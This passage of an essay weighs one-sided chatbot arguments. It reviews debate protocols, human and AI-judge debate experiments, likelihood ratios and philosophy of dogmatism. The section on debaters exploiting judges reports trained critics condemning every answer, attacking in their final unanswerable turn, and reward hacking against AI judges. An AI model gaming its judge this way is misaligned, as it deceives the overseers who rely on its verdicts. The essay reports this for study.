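3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These probabilities may imply a different figure for the claim from the one the estimator gave before. If so, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for having named the wrong one.
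5. The prover picks a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that sub-claim with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person answers the question that remains. The prover's final score depends on how far the estimator's last probability was from that answer, and on whether the prover named the right direction.

Suppose the earlier example, the number with two large prime factors, used ten ranges instead of 1,000. The estimator knows that the number is not prime, so it gives the prover's claim a probability of zero. It gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor and adds that exactly one range contains one, so its estimates are consistent. To score well, the prover would have to pick the range with the factor, where the 90% is badly wrong, but it cannot find that range either. A range picked at random probably has no factor, so the 90% estimate is off by only ten percentage points.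 If the prover divides that range into ten in the same way, the next error is about one point.

An honest prover wins because an estimator who starts with a misleading probability has to contradict it later or, in the last round, disagree with the person who answers. The stakes rise each round, so the prover's eventual gain outweighs the earlier losses.

#### The stability assumption

The estimator's defence also works against some sound arguments. Suppose a sound proof has 100 steps and needs all of them. A dishonest estimator can call each step 99% likely to be correct and still say the conclusion is false, by claiming that exactly one step is wrong. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the honest prover has no large error to expose.

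Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to offer a *stable* argument. An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. In their example of a more stable argument, two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study leaves at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

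When stability fails, an honest estimator can still beat a false argument, but the procedure is no longer guaranteed to accept true claims, because it rejects any claim whose only known arguments are delicate. This is a sensible way to treat arguments built from uncertain human judgments. Mathematicians, by contrast, accept proofs with hundreds of necessary steps because they can check every step. But rejecting delicate arguments also means that obfuscation remains a problem for many true claims.

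The theorem also requires the prover to know the answers to its own sub-claims. Each round can have only a few sub-claims, because the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with their number. The theorem's protection against false claims holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers found and fixed the error.

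#### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same kinds of problem with a simpler procedure. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a sub-claim for the next round.

Suppose Alice argues that most published papers on a question support her, and claims that two thirds do. If most papers do not support her, she must have miscounted at least a quarter of the ones she claims. Bob can pick one of those at random and have at least a 25% chance of catching a lie. If she had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could reverse the result, and a random check might find it just 2% of the time. Bob would object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

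Each further round of zooming in divides Bob's chance by four. With three rounds, the chance is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch a lie 95% of the time. Going through every sub-claim would take almost a million checks if each claim had 99 parts. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only gives answers.

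A listener can use the one-round version without an AI opponent. If the listener has a complete list of papers on a question, and a source says which two thirds of them support H, the listener can pick ten of those at random and read them. If half or fewer of the papers on the list really support H, all ten will pass less than 6% of the time, so ten passes have a likelihood ratio of at least about 18 in favour of the source's account of the literature. This assumes that the listener can tell whether each paper is sound and supports H, which may be the hard part.

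Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead people about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose one that also serves another purpose. In their model, a debater shades its reports by too little to lose the debate, but the information this conveys about an unrelated question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater who correctly argues that a drug works could, for example, choose true examples that make its manufacturer look unusually trustworthy. The judge should accept the verdict on the drug but treat the impression of the manufacturer as filtered evidence, because the other debater had no reason to challenge it.

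## Adding an opponent: what experiments with AI debates show

Researchers test whether an opponent talks judges out of false answers more often than true ones by using questions whose answers they know and asking judges what they think before and after a debate. They usually compare debate with a *consultancy*, in which a single source argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge may ask it questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case for H is in much the same position as that judge.

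### Debates about unfamiliar technology

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people recruited online. The questions covered ten technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and the first pictures of black holes. Each topic had a true and a false general statement and ten narrower questions, each with one true and one false answer. One question was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable.

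Judges first chose between the two general statements, which let the researchers arrange for about half the judges to start with a wrong belief. The judges then answered a narrower question, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate about the question and answered it again. They were told not to look anything up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, each making three statements of up to 100 words.

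Among the 92 people who judged a debate this way, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who took part in a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Yet average confidence rose more after a consultancy, from 57 to 73, than after a debate, from 58 to 68.

An accuracy of 57.6% is modest. Across all the questions, more than two fifths of the judges ended up with the false answer, even though the false side had a handicap. Each debater had to stay consistent with the general statement behind its answer, so the one on the false side of the airliner question had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could mention Concorde.

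### What a judge's verdict is worth

Suppose somebody reads a debate about H and decides that H is true. Their verdict is evidence for a person who has not read the debate, and its weight depends on how accurate such judges are. Take questions with two possible answers, each true half the time, and judges who are equally accurate whichever answer is true. A judge with accuracy *a* decides for H with probability *a* if H is true and 1 − *a* if it is false, so

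likelihood ratio of the verdict = *a* / (1 − *a*).

The table applies this to the results from Carro and colleagues. The ranges allow only for sampling error. The last column is for someone who starts with a 20% belief in H and hears that the verdict was for H.

| Verdict | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Range | Belief in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge after a consultancy | 48.8% | 0.95 | 0.6 to 1.5 | 19% |
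| One judge after a debate | 57.6% | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 25% |
| Three judges after a debate, votes weighted by confidence | 65.3% | 1.9 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 32% |
| A judge at least 85 confident after a debate | 75.0% | 3.0 | 1.8 to 6 | 43% |

For the third row, the researchers sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and gave confident judges' votes more weight. The last row covers only about 28% of the judgments in its sample, or roughly 60 people.

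These samples are small. The range for a single debate judge includes 1, so the experiment is good evidence that debates improved people's answers, but not that those answers were better than a coin toss.

The averages also depend on the mix of judges, half of whom started from a wrong belief. Judges who started from the right general belief were right 70.2% of the time after a debate, a ratio of 2.4. The others were right 44.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.8. On a subject that most people misunderstand, a typical judge's verdict for H might therefore be weak evidence against H.

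The formula can go badly wrong when the questions are not balanced. Rahman and colleagues tested AI judges on climate claims, about 80% of which were true. The formula would give a ratio of about 4 to a judge who called every claim true, although that judge's verdicts would be no evidence of which claims were true.

### Judges with strong opinions

For their main experiment, Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm opinions. They screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the debaters could cite both reliable articles and misinformation. The judges could question the debaters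 but could not see the articles.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% at their first guess to 70.1% at their final verdict over 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The ratio of correct to incorrect verdicts was therefore 2.3 after a debate and 1.5 after a consultancy. For the judges' first guesses in the debates, the ratio was already 1.7.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 56.0% but raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. Mainstream judges were easier to mislead about details, even though they were right about the pandemic in general. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

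The comparison between debate and consultancy was not entirely fair. After the consultancies, the researchers picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, based on their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These judges also had practice by then. Their initial accuracy was only about two points higher than in the consultancies, so they did not know much more about the claims, but careful readers may still gain more from a debate.

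### Where the improvement comes from

A judge should not multiply their own opinion by the ratio for a typical verdict, because their opinion before the debate already affects the verdict, and they would be counting it twice. To see what a debate itself adds, we can compare how often it corrects people who start out wrong with how often it misleads people who start out right. The published results give these figures:

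| Experiment | Started wrong, changed to right | Started right, changed to wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 0.9 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 3.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |

In both experiments, debates did better than consultancies because they misled far fewer of the judges who were already right. They corrected no more of the mistaken judges than consultancies did.

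The ratio in the last column shows how much weight a judge can give to their own change of mind. A judge who starts out 20% confident in H and is persuaded of it by a debate should end up at about 43%. If a consultancy persuades them instead, they should end up between 19% and 27%. A judge who starts at 20%, reads a debate and still rejects H should drop to about 15%.

The 3.3 is uncertain because only four judges in that experiment changed from right to wrong. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 1.2 to 9. Rahman and colleagues found a similar result with many more sessions, which makes a figure near 3 more believable.

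### Why earlier experiments disagreed

In the first tests, which Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reports more success with longer debates. Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the questions were about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge quotations that were guaranteed to be genuine. When people argued the two sides, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

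When AI systems did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, with no clear difference between the two. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as often as people did and kept repeating quotations. The AI consultants were also much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer, which made consultancy look safer than it would be with a skilled liar. Models are now much better at defending false claims.

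Khan and colleagues (2024) also used stories that the judge could not see. Their human judges reached 88% accuracy with AI debaters, according to Rahman and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried AI judges on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judges could read in full, and the advantage of debate was smaller. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates did not consistently do better than asking the judge directly.

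Much of this disagreement arises because only some experiments give the debaters a text that the judge can't see. A consultant can then leave out the passage that proves their answer wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence in this way. An opponent who has read the same text can quote the missing passage. If the judge can see the text, the opponent has to help by finding faults in the reasoning, which is harder.

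A chatbot usually knows many facts that its user does not, like a debater who can read a story hidden from the judge. Unlike the judge, the user has no guarantee that the quotations are genuine. The 84% and 88% are therefore probably too high for an ordinary debate between chatbots, and 58% to 70% is a better guide.

### When the judge can see everything

Even without a hidden text, an opponent can help if it knows more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy, only the proposer argued.

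The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so approving everything earned a poor score. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models they tried and made no clear difference in the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than a judge who saw only the solution, but in the other two it was no better. Judges in the successful pairs also nearly always worked through the solution themselves. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did so in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts from consultancies, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debates. Once it had a critic's opinion, it tended to summarise that opinion instead of checking it.

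The experiment had five pairs, and both problems appeared in the same two, so it cannot show which problem mattered more. The explanation still makes sense, because an opponent who knows no more than the judge has little to add, and even a good objection doesn't help a judge who doesn't check it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and reports that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

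The improvement came mainly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not give the same benefit.

A single critique was enough, as further rebuttals left the scores about the same. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without those rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Longer exchanges may be more useful to weaker judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened an AI judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Letting the first debater answer the second one's criticism then almost made up for the judge's weakness.

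### AI systems as judges

A user could also ask another AI system to judge the debate. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several models weaker than the debaters. The table gives the results for models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | Likelihood ratio before | Likelihood ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 13 | 24 |
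| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The only statistically significant changes were the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small model that anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell in the consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

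All of these models were more accurate before the debate than people were after one, probably because the answers were in the models' training data. For a question with a well-documented answer, a user would do better to ask a good model directly, without taking a side, than to read a debate and decide alone. Debate is more useful when the model's answer is doubtful, or when the user suspects that something other than the truth determined it.

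In other tests, the researchers instructed the AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it seemed to strengthen whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, though neither change was significant on its own. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

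Asking more copies of the same model did not help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels that did not need a consensus, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from the models alone.

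### Debaters who exploit a judge's mistakes

The debaters in these experiments were told to win but were not trained against a particular judge. Such training could teach them the judge's weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in theory that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors, and call this *judge hacking*. A diverse jury might reduce the risk, but adding jurors who share the same bias would not.

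Training experiments have produced this behaviour. In one, a critic and a proposer debated mathematics problems in front of a weaker AI judge. The proposed solutions improved, but the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, including correct ones, and the judge increasingly believed it. When the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with the solution first, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

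*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that when a single model was trained on an AI judge's scores, its scores kept rising while its accuracy on mathematics soon peaked and then fell. Training with a debate reduced this problem. An opponent therefore offers some protection against a source that has learned to please its judge, but a user should not let either side make a final argument that the other cannot answer.

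### Running a debate at home

A user can reproduce most of the Carro experiment with any good chatbot. The two opening cases should come from separate, neutrally worded conversations, so that neither debater sees the other's case before writing its own. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues found that when debaters take turns, the second has an advantage.

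The user can then give each chatbot the other's case and ask for one short reply. If the dispute is about a document, both chatbots should have it and support their points with exact quotations, which the user can search for in the text. This recreates the conditions in which debate has worked best. Objections are also worth checking, since the judges in the Elasky experiment gained nothing when they accepted the critic's claims without checking them.

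The order in which a judge reads the cases can also affect the verdict. Carro and colleagues swapped the order in half of their debates. With an AI judge, the user can try both orders in separate conversations. If the verdict always goes to whichever case came last, it is no evidence about H. A person's first reading would influence their second, but two friends can read the debate in different orders.

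Several judges are better than one if they decide separately. If three judges each had a ratio of 1.4 and made independent mistakes, a unanimous verdict would have a ratio of about 2.7, while a two-to-one verdict would have a ratio of only 1.4. Judges who read the same debate can be misled by the same argument, so the real ratio for a unanimous verdict is probably lower. Judges should write down their answers before talking to each other. In the Carro experiment, discussion among human judges left accuracy at about 62% but raised their average confidence from 66 to 71.

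Each judge should also record their confidence before and after. A rise in confidence after hearing only one side means very little, because the consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy. Rahman and colleagues scored the judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Judges' scores worsened from 0.27 to 0.34 after a consultancy, so they would have done better to answer 50% every time. After a debate, their scores improved from 0.27 to 0.23.

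High confidence is a better sign of accuracy after a debate, but judges are still overconfident. In the debates about short stories, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. In the Carro experiment, those who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time. Someone who feels 90% sure after a debate on an unfamiliar subject, and hasn't looked anything up, should probably treat that as about 75%.

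## Keeping a belief against an argument you cannot fault

A lay listener who asks a chatbot for the best case for H, and cannot fault it, should become only slightly more confident in H, going from 20% to 21% in the earlier example. This is hard to do because each step seems to follow, the listener has no reply to any of them, and barely changing their mind looks stubborn. Considering many such arguments together makes it easier to judge whether the listener really is being stubborn.

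### Policies for 100 claims

Suppose somebody tells a source to argue for 100 claims, of which 20 are true. The lay listener cannot fault 95% of the arguments for true claims and 90% of the arguments for false ones. If they accept every claim whose argument they cannot fault, they accept 19 true claims and 72 false ones, so 79% of the claims they accept are false. If they reject every claim, they avoid all the falsehoods but miss all 20 truths.

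The table compares these policies with stricter ones.

| When the listener accepts a claim | Truths accepted | Falsehoods accepted | Share of acceptances that are wrong | Falsehoods per truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| They find no flaw | 19 | 72 | 79% | 3.8 |
| They find no flaw, and three randomly chosen facts check out | 17 | 33 | 67% | 2.0 |
| They find no flaw, and the case survives an opponent | 17 | 22 | 56% | 1.3 |
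| They find no flaw, the facts check out, and the case survives an opponent | 15 | 10 | 40% | 0.7 |
| They find no flaw, and the claim itself passes a direct test | 18 | 4 | 17% | 0.2 |

The fact checks use the error rates that Costello and colleagues found for the standard GPT-4o. The opponent and the direct test are the same as in the earlier examples. The opponent defeats 70% of the false cases and 10% of the true ones, and the direct test confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones.

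Combining fact checks with an opponent probably works less well than the table suggests, because the opponent would expose some of the same false facts that the checks do. Between 40% and 56% of acceptances would then be wrong. Against GPT-4o under a truth constraint, three fact checks alone would still leave 78% of acceptances wrong.

The last column shows when a policy is better than rejecting everything. Accepting every unrefuted case is better only if believing a truth does at least 3.8 times as much good as believing a falsehood does harm. That could be true for a free stretching exercise that might cure a sore back, though the listener can try it without believing that it works. It would rarely be true for an argument that they should stop taking a prescribed heart drug.

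Results from real debates are close to the table's figure for an opponent. Suppose a listener starts by rejecting all 100 claims and changes their mind as often as the judges in Carro and colleagues' study. After hearing only one side, they would accept 8 truths and 35 falsehoods, so 81% of the claims they accepted would be false. After debates, they would accept 7 truths and 9 falsehoods, or 56% false, although the estimate for falsehoods is very rough. Counting only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised the judges' accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%, but raising the threshold to 85 added just one more percentage point.

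The listener can adjust a probability instead of accepting or rejecting the argument outright. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a lay listener who ignores all 100 one-sided arguments and stays at 20% scores 0.160. One who updates perfectly on each argument scores 0.159, so ignoring them loses almost no accuracy. An expert who leaves only 30% of false cases unrefuted would improve from 0.160 to 0.116 by updating, and so loses much more accuracy by ignoring them.

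### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that people can know something even when they cannot fault an argument against it. He counts people as open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to become less confident after they have spent time on it, found every step compelling and failed to expose a flaw. He thinks people sometimes should not be open-minded in this sense. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), he also applies this to disputed subjects, such as vaccines, global warming, who shot John F. Kennedy and whether God exists.

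Fantl first claims that knowledge can survive a puzzling counterargument. Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves, and people who cannot find his mistake still know that things move. Fantl adds that people should act on what they know. Somebody who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it, and knowing that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it. So a person who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone should disregard an argument that he acted under orders, even if they can't find the flaw.

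Most of the dispute is about whether the first claim holds for controversial subjects. Fantl thinks that amateurs can sometimes keep their knowledge more easily than experts. An amateur can reason that a technical argument would look convincing to somebody who doesn't really understand it, and so not be surprised that it does.

The survival ratio rests on similar reasoning. Suppose an amateur and an expert are both 99% sure of something, and neither can find a flaw in an argument against it. With the ratios used for the lay listener and the expert, the amateur's confidence should drop to 98.9% and the expert's to 96.9%.

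The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objects that an expert who found the argument flawless would become less confident, and that the amateur should too. Fantl replies that the amateur can presume an expert would find the flaw. If the amateur learns that experts have tried and failed, that is new evidence, and the amateur may no longer know that the belief is true. This seems right, and it means the amateur's position is only as secure as their grounds for thinking an expert could answer the argument.

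Ballantyne also doubts that amateurs' sense of what is obvious is reliable, since they have not trained it on a representative sample of the evidence. Fantl answers that this sense is sometimes enough, and that amateurs have other support for many beliefs. Most people have good grounds to believe that the Earth goes round the Sun, although few could defend that belief against a skilled opponent.

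Another worry is that people will apply Fantl's rule when they only *think* they know. Fantl compares his rule to the rule that a dish without peanuts is safe for somebody with a peanut allergy. That rule is true even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients could do great harm by following it. But a listener who cannot fault an argument is like a cook who isn't sure about the ingredients. Fantl grants that his book gives little advice on how people can tell when they know something.

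The listener can use the survival ratio without settling whether they know their belief is true, because they only have to estimate how often they would miss the flaws in a false case. But the ratio also requires them to lower their confidence slightly, where Fantl would sometimes have them not lower it at all. One argument takes the amateur only from 99% to 98.9%, which hardly matters. A hundred independent arguments of the same strength, all unrefuted, would take them to about 31%. A hundred arguments from one chatbot would be nowhere near independent, but a hundred from unconnected people might be, and a rule that told the amateur to ignore all of those would be a bad one.

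Someone who has decided not to change their mind can still read the argument. Fantl thinks this can be worthwhile to satisfy curiosity, to understand the person making the argument, or to persuade an audience. He finds it awkward in conversation, because pretending to be open to persuasion is deceptive and admitting that one isn't can seem arrogant. Miriam Schleifer McCormick, another critic, thinks he exaggerates the difficulty. The difficulty is much smaller with a chatbot, because a user can just ask it to explain the argument.

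### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

Fantl's conclusion resembles an older puzzle, which Saul Kripke presented in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972 and Gilbert Harman published in 1973. If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is evidence against a truth and is therefore misleading. I should disregard evidence I know is misleading. So once I know something, I may disregard all future evidence against it. Fantl accepts a version of this conclusion, but most philosophers think the argument must contain a mistake.

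*Epistemic Paradoxes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a driver who knows that their car is in the car park. A reliable colleague, Doug, then reports seeing a tow truck take away a car just like it. Kripke's reasoning would let the driver dismiss the report as misleading. Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge, and this became the standard answer. After hearing Doug, the driver no longer knows where the car is, and so no longer knows that Doug's report is misleading.

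A numerical example shows where the reasoning fails. Suppose the driver is 99% sure that the car is still there. Doug would report a tow 90% of the time if there had been one, and one time in a thousand if there had not. Before Doug speaks, the driver can be 99.1% sure that either Doug will report no tow or his report will be wrong. But that is almost entirely because Doug will probably report no tow. If he does report a tow, there is a 90% chance that he is right.

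Kripke pointed out that Harman's answer does not stop a dogmatist from avoiding the evidence in advance, while they still know it would be misleading. A common reply uses I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that looking at free evidence never makes a rational person's decisions worse on average.

Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, replies without using probabilities. Someone picks up a suitcase, judges that it weighs about 15 kg and believes that it weighs less than 18 kg. They could find out whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. A dogmatist would reason that it is better not to look, because the answer will either leave their belief unchanged or make them give up a true belief. But the answer will change their mind only if the suitcase does weigh more than 17.5 kg, and in that case they have no good reason to think that it weighs less than 18 kg, so they have no reason to avoid finding out.

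Harman's answer also does not explain why anybody should pay attention to counterevidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects the paradox's starting point instead. A student can know that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so, yet be ready to believe a trustworthy friend who says the teacher has cancelled it. She knows about the exam but was never in a position to know that *all* evidence against it would be misleading. Weak counterevidence also poses no difficulty for anyone who thinks in degrees of belief, since it can lower a 99% belief to 98.9% without overturning it.

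Good's theorem assumes that people weigh evidence correctly, but the listeners in the conspiracy experiments did not. Salow allows that people who expect to respond irrationally to evidence can avoid it without being dogmatic. So, unlike a perfect reasoner, a listener who knows that persuasive writing sways them too much has a reason not to ask a chatbot for a one-sided case.

### How discounting a source differs from dogmatism

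An auditor who expects a company to present a biased list of facts can largely ignore the list when it arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to separate a sensible precaution from Kripke's paradox. The auditor is relying on evidence about how the company chose the facts, not on the truism that evidence against a truth is misleading.

Salow gives a similar example. Somebody reads in a newspaper that Arsenal won last night. A few of the other papers will probably have printed the wrong result, so if somebody else picks out a paper *because* it disagrees, the reader can reasonably keep their belief. A chatbot's case against a belief is like the second newspaper if the user asked for a case against it.

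The auditor's and the reader's reasons for discounting evidence do not depend on which conclusion they prefer. The auditor should give the list no extra weight for supporting what they already suspected, and the reader should discount a welcome argument from a chatbot as heavily as an unwelcome one. Someone who follows Kripke's reasoning cannot treat welcome and unwelcome evidence alike, because their only ground for dismissing evidence is that it contradicts what they believe.

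A listener who is discounting the source can also name what would change their mind. For a claim about a drug, this might be a systematic review that supports the claim, or a pharmacist who reads the argument and finds no flaw. They should write this down before reading the argument, so they can't raise the standard afterwards. A consistent dogmatist would have nothing to write, because they would have to treat the review and the pharmacist's opinion as misleading too.

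### How the policy goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to remember that a chatbot could have argued the opposite only when its conclusion is unwelcome. Yudkowsky's *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* warns about this kind of selective doubt. He once told his mother that experts who claim to be 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time, and hastily added that she should apply this even-handedly. She replied that it was great and she was going to use it all the time. He also told a man about people who use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being one of them without identifying a flaw in what he had said.

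Yudkowsky calls this a *fully general counterargument*, an objection you can raise against any claim, true or false. He cites Taber and Lodge, who found that people spend more effort attacking arguments they disagree with, and that politically knowledgeable people are more prone to this because they know more they can use against those arguments. Learning to discount a source could therefore make a well-informed person's beliefs worse.

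Small lapses add up. Suppose the lay listener meets twenty independent unrefuted arguments about H, ten on each side. If they give each one its proper weight, the arguments cancel and the listener stays at 20%. If they dismiss the ten unwelcome ones and give the ten welcome ones their proper ratio of 1.06, they reach 30%. If they also overrate each welcome argument, treating its ratio as 1.5, they reach 94%. In both cases, the listener has in effect filtered their own evidence. They might notice this by asking themselves when they last dismissed an argument they liked because its source could have argued the other side.

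Alexander makes a related complaint in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), on Slate Star Codex. Anyone can find a bias that might explain an opinion. People might support a colony on the Moon because of science fiction, or oppose one because they dislike technology. People also notice biases against their own side much more readily. In one experiment, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians each thought a video meant to be neutral favoured the other side.

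He still thinks it is fair to point out a bias if it is surprising, if somebody can measure it, or if a less biased source is available. "A company told this chatbot to recommend its product" could meet all three conditions, since a user may not know about the instruction, can measure how often the chatbot recommends the product, and can ask a different chatbot. "It's only an AI, and AI can argue anything" meets none of them. That objection becomes useful only when somebody estimates how often this kind of system defends false claims and how often the listener would notice.

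A listener can also make the mistake of throwing out new facts along with the argument that contained them. Suppose a user asks for the case against keeping an old gas heater and gets nine vague reasons and a claim that the manufacturer has recalled the model. The user can discount the reasons but should look up the recall. If it is real, it matters just as much as if a neighbour had mentioned it. A listener who can't remember which facts in a case were new to them has probably made this mistake.

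The last mistake is never changing a belief. In his essay on Slate Star Codex, Alexander writes that he will not admit "even the slightest possibility" that a clever new theory of the Early Bronze Age is right. His own reasoning supports leaving a 20% belief at 20%, not lowering it to zero. A listener who keeps adding conditions after the earlier ones have been met is refusing to change their mind, no longer just discounting the source.

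Alexander describes a better policy, which he attributes to responsible doctors. They ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, and wait for repeated studies, meta-analyses and the institutions that review them. They are slow to accept true discoveries, but they accept them eventually.

### The cost when everybody ignores arguments

Somebody has to take the new studies seriously before there is anything to review. Alexander admits people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky. But he thinks they are also the only people who can find out that something basic is wrong and publicise it until others are willing to consider it. If everyone waited for the consensus to change, a mistaken one would never be corrected.

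Taking arguments seriously is safest for people who can refute most of the false ones. If an expert read the cases for all 100 claims, 19 true claims and 24 false ones would be left unrefuted, and further checks could begin with those 43. It is therefore more useful for a lay listener who cannot fault an argument to show it to somebody who knows the subject than to believe it or forget it.

But a language model can write arguments much faster than an expert can examine them, so before asking an expert for help, the listener should check the main facts and ask another model for its best objection.

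## Moral arguments, where no answer key exists

A pharmacist is a good person to ask about an argument for a drug, because pharmacists have a record of being right about drugs. Moral philosophers have no such record on whether eating meat is wrong. Many have thought hard about it, but they disagree, and no trial will show who is right.

The survival ratio has the same problem. Researchers can count how many people each side of a moral question persuades, but they can't tell which side was false. A listener who practises on twenty moral questions can't look up the answers afterwards.

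The listener can still put limits on the ratio. Suppose they ask a model for the best case on each side of 20 disputed moral questions and find no flaw in either case on 16 of them. If each question has one right answer, at least 16 of the 20 true cases and at least 16 of the 20 false ones survived. The survival ratio is therefore between 16/20 and 20/16, or 0.8 and 1.25. On a similar question, an unrefuted argument from a source with an assigned side should leave a 20% belief between 17% and 24%, and the listener can't tell whether it should rise or fall.

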